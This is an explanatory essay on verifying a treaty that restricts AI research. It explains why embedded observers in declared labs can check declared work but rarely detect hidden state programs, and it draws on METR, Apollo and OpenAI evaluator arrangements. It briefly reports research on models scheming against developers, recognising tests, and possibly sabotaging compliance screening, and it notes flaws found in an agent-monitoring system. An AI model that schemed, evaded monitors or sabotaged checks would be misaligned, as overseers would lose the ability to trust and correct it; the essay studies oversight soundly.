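# Why co-located observers can verify declared AI research but cannot rule out hidden programs

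## Research exemptions, joint staffing and the two questions a verifier must answer

An international agreement to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. One proposed method is to place observers from other states, or from an international body, inside the laboratories that are still allowed to do AI research. These observers can learn a good deal about the laboratory they work in but very little about any laboratory that its government never reported. A state that intends to cheat therefore has every reason to do so where there are no observers.

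No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, so this discussion relies on proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has produced an unusually detailed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces it.

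### What the draft would restrict

A training run is an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI model until its outputs improve. Engineers use it instead of writing the model's behavior line by line. Training needs specialized processors called AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Large models need thousands of these chips, wired together into a cluster inside a data center. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do about 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision. Analysts usually measure a training run by the total number of operations it uses, abbreviated FLOP.

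The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a facility that the state or company has declared to the verifying body. The cluster limit supports the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under favorable conditions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

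These limits would not hold for long if research continued as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, and the same 16 chips could train it in under a month. A single invention can also exceed this rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave roughly a sevenfold saving by itself. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The restricted research covers better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips.

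### Why some research would stay legal

Under the draft treaty, a division of the verifying body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments must prevent *prohibited* research. *Controlled* research may continue if the government monitors it and opens it to the division for review. The division could revise the classification as the technology changes. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A separate clause lets the verifying body authorize training for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and similar purposes, in some cases even above 10^24 FLOP.

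A research exemption is a clause that permits specified AI research the agreement would otherwise prohibit. Some exemption is hard to avoid. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, one of which is a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over years. Researchers would have to do that work while the restrictions are still in force, and much of it requires working with capable models on real clusters.

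Under milder proposals, too, permitted work would continue in the same companies as before, probably with many of the same people. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The Washington think tank IFP proposed a definition of pacing: once the riskiest automated research passes a set threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from it to wider use of existing AI, safety research, and work that makes society more resilient.

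That overlap makes an exemption risky. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) contrasts AI with chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it indicates a problem. A cluster of AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so finding one doesn't show what it is used for. The code overlaps too. Evaluators may train a model further to find out whether it has a dangerous ability, using much the same tools that make models more capable. An active AI research team with a large cluster would be evidence of a violation under a total ban, but an exemption makes the team lawful, so the verifier has to judge what it is doing.

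Exemptions also have a benefit, because researchers with legal jobs in a declared laboratory are easier to track than researchers without jobs. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which dates from 1994 and kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work for this reason. It is unclear whether this benefit would outweigh the extra cover that exemptions provide for cheating. The answer probably depends on how well the exempt laboratories are monitored.

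### Joint staffing and three ways to cheat

Joint staffing, in which embedded observers or researchers from several parties work together in a declared laboratory, is one way to watch them. An embedded, or co-located, observer is a person from another state, an international body or an independent evaluator who works inside the laboratory with continuing access. The draft contains two versions. In the first, American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility would have to approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and either side could refuse. In the second, the verifying body could keep auditors from the two countries inside selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI developers or projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

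How much these people could catch depends on where the cheating happens. Three hypothetical cases separate the possibilities.

**Prohibited work inside the declared laboratory.** Suppose a laboratory has permission to test existing models for dangerous abilities, but a few of its staff use the same cluster at night to try out a new training algorithm and log the jobs as safety tests. Because the chips, the people and the code are all in the building where the observers work, the observers have a real chance of finding the prohibited work, though they may miss it.

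**Declared results carried to an undeclared site.** A team doing permitted research on how models learn discovers a method that halves the cost of training. One member describes it to colleagues at a data center the government never declared, and they use it to train a prohibited model. The observers may have watched the discovery and correctly found nothing wrong with it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure, so searching people at the gate would not help much. Knowledge can also travel the other way. A covert group might develop a method on a small secret cluster and then want to train with it on a large monitored one. Scher proposes that inspectors review all training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could expose the scheme at the declared site.

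A government could run a secret program with no link to the declared laboratory. It could leave some chips out of its declaration, recruit engineers who never worked at an exempt laboratory, and build a data center on a military base. Scher describes this kind of adversary as a "secret Manhattan Project for ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Observers could work at the declared laboratory for years without coming across any trace of the program.

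Diversion is using a declared laboratory, its chips or its results for prohibited work, so it covers both the night-time trials and the leaked training method. A hidden program is prohibited AI work that uses undeclared sites, chips or teams. The data center on the military base and the undeclared site that received the leaked method are both hidden programs.

Scher catalogs 28 measures for verifying research restrictions and groups them by target. Full-time auditors are among the measures for declared organizations. The measures against covert projects are different and include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants.

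### Correct and complete declarations

The same division appears in the theory of verification, in a distinction that comes from nuclear safeguards. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party was obliged to declare. A verifier has to ask about both, because a correct declaration can still leave out an entire data center.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turned the distinction into a list of tasks for AI. They began with a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses and adapted it to computing. In simplified form, a verifier has to establish that:

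- **Declared uses comply.** The laboratory really did what it declared (this model came from that data and that code), and what it did is within the rules.
- **Known data centers are fully accounted for.** No large job ran on a declared cluster without appearing in the declarations.
- **No hidden data centers exist.** There are no undeclared clusters that could serve for violations, whether they stand alone, sit inside a known data center or consist of many small groups of chips in different places.

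If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies. This argument is deductive, so a gap in any one task leaves the conclusion unproved, however well the verifier has done the others.

Baker and colleagues put this in terms of detection probability, the chance that a measure raises an alarm within a stated period if a violation is taking place. A party that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the probabilities for the three tasks are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability for the whole regime is therefore roughly the smallest of them:

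P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

If a verification regime detected three ways of cheating 90%, 80% and 20% of the time (invented figures), a well-informed cheater would choose the third and be caught about 20% of the time. Using better observers to raise the first figure from 90% to 99% would not change that result.

This is a simplification, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the routes cost about the same and that the cheater does not spread small violations across several of them. The cost assumption matters for joint staffing because a state that cannot misuse its best laboratory has to find other chips and people, which takes money and time even if nobody ever detects the result. So observers can make cheating more expensive without making a hidden program any easier to find.

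Embedded observers contribute mostly to the first task. They help with the second at their own site if they can see what all of its chips are doing. They contribute almost nothing to the third, yet Scher concludes that data centers unknown to the verifier are the most difficult challenge for research restrictions. The commentary to the 2025 draft acknowledges that gathering chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a government tries to undermine its own chip count.

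The scheme is also limited for verifying research, because Baker and colleagues designed it for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Experiments with new algorithms can need far fewer chips. A verifier could complete all three tasks at that scale and still miss a small group doing banned research, which is partly why the draft treaty sets its own threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

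### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are far from adopting any of these measures. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the two countries' summit of September 2026, called the Lima statement their only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva dialogue had not continued after the change of administration in Washington.

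The September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). It did produce a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a commitment to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In mid-November the two sides were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

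Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

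None of these understandings limits AI research, and the quoted commitments on the dialogue and the incident channel do not provide for inspectors. No agreement in force appears to place foreign observers in AI laboratories. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China, which would be an early step toward such an agreement. For now, evidence on what embedded observers can do has to come from older arms control treaties and from the independent evaluators that a few AI companies have let in.

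## What embedded observers can establish about the work they are shown

An observer inside a laboratory works mostly by comparing the research the laboratory has declared with the plans, code, logs and results its staff produce. If the declaration is false, some of those records should conflict with it or with each other. How well this works depends on how much the observer is allowed to read and whether they can recognize prohibited work.

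### Following one project through its records

Suppose a laboratory with a research exemption registers a three-month project to train variants of an existing model and measure how often each deceives its users. The plan allows 64 H100 chips and at most 10^21 FLOP per run. Those chips could complete a run of that size in about 11 hours at 40% of their peak speed.

The observer can start from the registered plan. Scher proposes that organizations likely to do restricted research send their plans to the verifying body in advance, with software doing much of the screening to save time. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations. Registration also makes it harder for a team that avoided it to claim to have misunderstood the rules.

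Observers must next check that the code does what the plan describes. A few people could not read all the code a large laboratory writes, so Scher suggests having an AI system screen it, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system could report only what matters for compliance, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm, without revealing the algorithm. This approach is not ready to use, because observers would need proof that the screening ran every time it should have, and the system would have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the check.

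Cluster logs record which job used which chips and for how long. If one job held all 64 chips for a week, it could have used about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, fifteen times the registered maximum and more than the draft treaty allows without approval. An observer can make this comparison without understanding the research, but it covers only jobs in the log. Confirming that none are missing requires compute accounting, a separate measure.

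The observer can also compare the project's staff list with building entry records and the names attached to code changes. If the list has twelve names but twenty people are writing the code, the other eight need an explanation. Scher points out that companies already use entry logs and network monitoring to catch employees who secretly hold a second job. Stricter monitoring would have researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices.

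Meetings are harder to audit, but an observer's continuing presence may help most there. A team with a false cover story has to keep it up in planning sessions and casual conversation for months, in front of someone who knows the field. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that no restricted research is active or planned. These statements would cost little, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

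Finally, the results should fit the stated purpose. A project on deception should produce measurements of deception. If its main product is a model that has become much better at programming, the observer has reason to ask why. Scher recommends outside testing of models for such unexplained gains, but treats a gain as grounds for investigation, not proof. Researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

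A verifier could instead require the laboratory to keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Scher thinks laboratories would accept this more easily than embedded auditors, but that it would give weaker evidence. The evidence would probably be weaker partly because a remote inspector has to know what to ask for, while an observer on site can quickly follow up on anything odd.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

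Other industries have had observers of this kind for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch daily operations and check that the plant follows the rules. Scher cites them as the precedent for full-time auditors in AI laboratories. Bank regulators also sometimes place supervisors in a bank's offices alongside its employees.

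Both precedents show that an outsider can work inside a sensitive organization for years without stopping its work. They are less helpful on what an AI observer would look for. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with its license and written technical limits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI has few comparable standards. AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

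A treaty could avoid part of this problem by choosing rules that are easy to check. An observer could verify a limit of 10^24 FLOP much as an inspector verifies a pressure limit. A rule that a project must not advance general AI capabilities would be harder to check, and is much closer to the kind of claim Cotra has in mind.

### The arrangements of 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also used the banking comparison in his proposal *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and set out three steps. In the first, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability*"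 of any pacing commitment and said Anthropic would take it without waiting for others.

The claim is plausible for a promise that a company makes about its own conduct. It does not apply to Amodei's third step, trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, where the essay treats verification as an unsolved problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later included embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation.

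Anthropic began the first step in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic supplied the six team members with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that it cannot veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

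Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish all the evidence about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or commercial rivals. Evaluators can see that evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

These terms gave METR more freedom than it had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or block it. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

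OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, followed in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), and may talk to the staff responsible. Each has its own task:

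- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. They are testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring again.
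- Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs. They report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings.

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can check. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it in conversation only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

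That last rule matters for meetings, which leave less evidence than code does. Under a treaty, a remark overheard in a planning session might be the first sign of a violation. An observer under Apollo's terms would need a document or log to support the remark before making it public, unless the laboratory chose to confirm it. The rule protects employees and the company from being misquoted, but it also gives a dishonest laboratory some control over which leads become public findings.

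### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The best-documented case of embedded observation so far is METR's work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, which aimed to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

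METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Comparing METR's findings with Anthropic's public statements is more useful for judging what an observer can do. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would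 have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Access to private figures gives observers a real check on correctness. Anthropic's statement was defensible, but someone with the private figures could see that it left out something important, which an outsider reading only the public report could not have known.

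METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems among the assessment's main limitations.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An observer enforcing a treaty exemption for safety research would need to make nearly the same measurement. Anthropic could withdraw the check because the arrangement was voluntary, so a treaty would have to make it compulsory.

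Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. That is a serious reason, especially if the aim is to slow the race, but the redactions still leave everyone outside the company relying on METR's judgment.

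### Recognizing work that could serve two purposes

An observer with complete access would still have to judge what a piece of research is for. The observer can see from the code what a training run does, but whether the run counts as safety research depends on what the team hopes to learn and how else the result could be used. In the invented project on deception, the staff might write hundreds of tasks in which a model can succeed either honestly or by lying. Those tasks would help them study deception, but they might also be useful for training a more capable negotiator.

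Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI combines monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs, which shows how closely alignment research can overlap with work on better training methods. Someone who finds and fixes a fault in a training run may make the model safer, and will often make it more capable as well. If a treaty permitted alignment research but banned work on better training methods, inspectors could reasonably disagree about which of the two they were watching.

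Even an honest plan can lead to a prohibited result because, as Scher notes, the downstream effects of research are hard to predict. Observers could ask the verifying body to restrict the follow-up work, but only after the discovery.

Observers can judge intent more easily from a series of decisions than from a single run. If the staff of a project studying deception repeatedly keep the variants that are best at programming and discard the ones most useful for understanding deception, the pattern is suspicious even though each choice has an innocent explanation. Apollo Research recommends that outsiders examine a model's whole training process, including intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo wants to catch models that scheme against their developers, but the same information would help an observer see what the developers were trying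 to improve.

Observers need expertise to interpret that history. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's arrangement, saying that evaluators need skill and repeatable tests as well as access. The people best able to recognize a disguised capabilities experiment are probably those who have run capabilities experiments, and many of them work or have worked for the companies under review.

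### How much a random sample would catch

This example shows how much it matters whether observers can recognize prohibited work. Suppose a laboratory carries out 1,000 runs a month, and 10 of them are prohibited work disguised as something else. Observers choose 50 runs at random and examine them closely.

Each disguised run has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about 0.95^10, or 60%, and the observers pick at least one about 40% of the time. If the laboratory goes on cheating at the same rate for three months, that chance rises to just under 79%, which seems promising for observers who are meant to stay for years.

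Those figures assume that a reviewer always recognizes a disguised run. If the reviewer recognizes one only half the time, each disguised run has a 2.5% chance of exposure:

P(detection in a month) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^10 ≈ 22%

Over three months, this chance rises to about 53%. If reviewers recognize only one disguised run in ten, the monthly chance is about 5%. To make up for a tenfold drop in the recognition rate, observers would have to examine ten times as many runs.

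The number of runs will probably grow, too. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they now try far more ideas. If the laboratory in the example ran 5,000 experiments a month and the observers still examined 50, the chance of catching one of the ten disguised runs would fall from 22% to about 5%.

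This is a strong argument for automated screening. Suppose software checks all 1,000 runs, flags half of the disguised ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The observers then have about 55 flagged runs to examine, nearly the same workload as before. On average, 5 of those runs are disguised, whereas a random sample of 50 would include only one disguised run every two months. Scher expects automated methods to be the best way to monitor declared organizations, with people stepping in when the software finds something.

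The improvement may be smaller in practice. A laboratory would probably disguise all ten runs in the same way, so software that missed one would tend to miss the rest. Observers should therefore keep drawing some runs at random and examine every unusually large run, whatever the software's results. They would also need to test the software themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

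### Independence, staffing and scope

Anthropic lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they examine. An evaluator can also depend on a company for income, future jobs or continued access.

METR is fairly independent financially. Donations fund it, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it receives free model access and tokens (credit for using the models) from the companies it studies. Conflicts over jobs are harder to avoid because the same small group of specialists can work for either evaluators or AI companies. One member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and refuses work that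 would misrepresent its research.

Goodfire's position looks more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and was turned down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI, but he still welcomes the extra help.

Rules about money and jobs do not stop an evaluator from depending on a company for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. There is some evidence that it criticizes companies anyway, since it publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about the early-warning threshold and told readers how much of the key evidence was missing. But neither finding would have forced Anthropic to shut anything down, and an observer whose report could end a laboratory's most valuable project would face much more pressure.

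If a careful review of one run takes a working day, the 50 reviews a month in the sampling example would occupy about two and a half people, roughly what METR had at Anthropic during the autumn assessment. They would have no time left for interviews, meetings or learning how the laboratory works. Six people can do more, and software could help them, but a treaty covering several large companies would need far more specialists than METR and Apollo have supplied so far.

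Mowshowitz objects mainly to the scope of OpenAI's program. Mowshowitz thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged but may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz also credits OpenAI with choosing capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to, and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the largest reinforcement learning run. That is a sensible place to look for a dangerous model, but a laboratory could put work it wanted to hide from treaty inspectors in a different run.

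### From willing companies to rival states

The companies in all of these arrangements consented to them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, negotiated the terms and had reasons to want a credible report. None of the evaluators works for a rival government or has entered a laboratory whose owners wanted to keep them out.

Anthropic could show METR sensitive evidence because it could stop METR from publishing it. But redaction would not protect a secret from an observer employed by a competing state, since the secret would be lost as soon as the observer read it. A host government would therefore try to limit what observers see. American inspectors in a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese inspectors in an American one, might well learn less than METR did in eleven weeks.

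Observers placed under a treaty would be more independent of the laboratory, because the treaty, not the company, would guarantee their access. But they would answer to a government that might want to copy the laboratory's methods or accuse a rival of cheating on thin evidence. Scher's idea of an AI reviewer that reports only violations is partly a response to the risk of copying. Both governments would have to trust the same software before it could replace a human reader, and building software that either side would trust is still a research problem.

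## Why a clean report says little about hidden programs

Suppose two rival governments settle their differences over access, and after a year the observers in a declared laboratory issue a clean report, stating that they found no violation. The government that sent them now has good reason to be more confident about that laboratory. It has very little reason to be more confident that the host has no secret program elsewhere. The argument for this runs as follows:

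1. Observers see only the places, people and records to which they have access.
2. The host decides what to declare, and so decides where the observers work.
3. A capable cheater keeps prohibited work away from the observers.
4. Observers are therefore almost as likely to issue a clean report when a hidden program exists as when there is none.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues similarly that a regime for AI chips that cannot find hidden facilities monitors only the computing power that states choose to show. It compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling monitored facilities than on finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight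 would put inspectors on site, but only two would keep track of where AI researchers work.

The first three statements have exceptions, though. A hidden program may need something from the declared laboratory, which gives observers a chance to notice it. How strongly a clean report counts as evidence against a hidden program depends on how often that happens.

### How far a clean report should move the estimate

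Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. It needs three numbers:

- p is the probability, before the report, that the host has a hidden program.
- d is the detection probability, here the chance that observers raise an alarm if the host has a hidden program.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that they raise an alarm if it has none.

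A clean report can come about in two ways. The host may have a hidden program that the observers missed, which has probability p(1 − d). Or it may have no hidden program and the observers raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). To find the probability of a hidden program after a clean report, divide the first figure by the sum of the two:

P(hidden program | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

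Take 100 hosts, 20 of which have hidden programs, and observers who never raise a false alarm but detect 5% of hidden programs. The observers expose one of the 20. The other 99 hosts all receive clean reports, and 19 of them are cheating. The probability that a host with a clean report is cheating is therefore 19/99, or 19.2%, compared with 20% before anyone looked. With the same starting probability and no false alarms, other detection probabilities give these results:

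| Detection probability (d) | Probability of a hidden program after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

Nobody knows the true starting probability, and officials would disagree about it. If one official started at 60% and another at 5%, a clean report from observers with a 5% detection probability would lower their estimates only to 58.8% and 4.8%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before. With a detection probability of 90%, their estimates would fall to 13% and 0.5%, which might be close enough for them to support the same policy.

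For a clean report to lower the probability of a hidden program from 20% to 5%, the detection probability must be about 79%, and to lower it to 1%, 96%. The table's 90% row is close to a target used in nuclear safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models the chance that a secret weapons program evades discovery, cites a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. Inspectors can aim that high partly because they can measure declared material and compare it with written accounts. The paper's model also applies the 90% figure to undeclared enrichment, which seems optimistic.

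Embedded AI observers probably belong near the top of the table. They can detect a hidden program only if it leaves a trace in the declared laboratory and they recognize the trace. If one hidden program in five leaves a trace and observers recognize a quarter of those traces, they have a 5% chance of detecting a given program. Both figures are guesses, and the results from METR and the other evaluators now working inside AI companies don't provide better estimates because those evaluators aren't looking for hidden state programs.

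Years of clean reports are only weak evidence that no hidden program exists. If each year brought an independent 5% chance of detecting a hidden program, ten clean years would lower the estimated probability that one exists from 20% to about 13%. But the years are not independent, because a program that shares no staff, chips or methods with the declared laboratory stays invisible to the observers year after year. If four in five hidden programs are like that, the chance of detection can never exceed 20%, however long the observers stay, and the estimate can never fall below about 17%.

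An alarm would change the estimate much more than a clean report. If observers have a 5% chance of detecting a hidden program and a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean report lowers the estimated probability that one exists from 20% to 19.3%, while an alarm raises it to about 56%. Observers could therefore provide useful leads occasionally, even if a government learns little from their clean reports.

Weak assurance can also be enough to deter a cheater. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) gives the example of nuclear warheads hidden on satellites. Inspecting a tenth of the satellites with equipment that recognizes a warhead 90% of the time would provide only 43% assurance that no more than five warheads are deployed. Yet a state that had deployed five would face a 37% chance of discovery, which might well deter it.

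Embedded observers give less assurance about hidden programs. A cheater who gains G by escaping detection and loses L by getting caught should expect a net loss only if d × L is greater than (1 − d) × G, where d is the chance of detection. The penalty must exceed about 1.7 times the gain if that chance is 37%, and 19 times the gain if it is 5%.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there, to the extent that the search would have found it. Observers who walk through every room of a declared data center without seeing an extra cluster have strong evidence that the building doesn't contain one, because their chance of detecting it was close to 100%. The same walk gives them almost no evidence about whether there is a cluster at a military base in another province, since their chance of detecting one there was close to zero.

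A suspicious government might make the opposite mistake and treat a clean report as proof of skillful concealment. An essay on the website Read the Sequences discusses a notorious example from 1942, when Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested that a fifth column was biding its time. A fifth column might delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. Similarly, a clean report should normally lower the estimated probability of a hidden program slightly or leave it unchanged.

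In one exceptional case, when honest hosts set off more alarms than cheating ones, a clean report raises the estimated probability of a hidden program. A state with a hidden program might keep its declared laboratory unusually tidy to avoid attention, whereas honest laboratories lose logs and mislabel jobs. If honest hosts set off alarms 10% of the time and cheating hosts only 5%, a clean report would raise the estimate from 20% to 20.9%. The effect is tiny, and a government would need evidence about how cheaters behave before relying on it.

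### Traces that could reach the observers

The claim that cheaters keep their work away from observers is most plausible for a covert state project with excellent security, one of three kinds of violator Scher considers. It is less plausible for an established company, which might have to hide the work from its own government as well as the observers. Even a state project may get some of its people, ideas and chips from the declared laboratory.

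Few people have the necessary expertise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Scher more recently put the number for frontier AI research at thousands or tens of thousands. An observer who had worked beside a team for a year would probably notice if its best training engineer left abruptly and never turned up at another employer.

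The number of departures would be a weaker clue. In a laboratory of 400 people where 10% leave in a normal year, ten recruits to a secret program would raise departures from about 40 to 50. Chance alone would produce a total that high once every 15 to 20 years, so an inspectorate watching five such laboratories would see one false signal every three or four years. It would learn more from who had left, especially if all ten recruits knew how to run very large training jobs.

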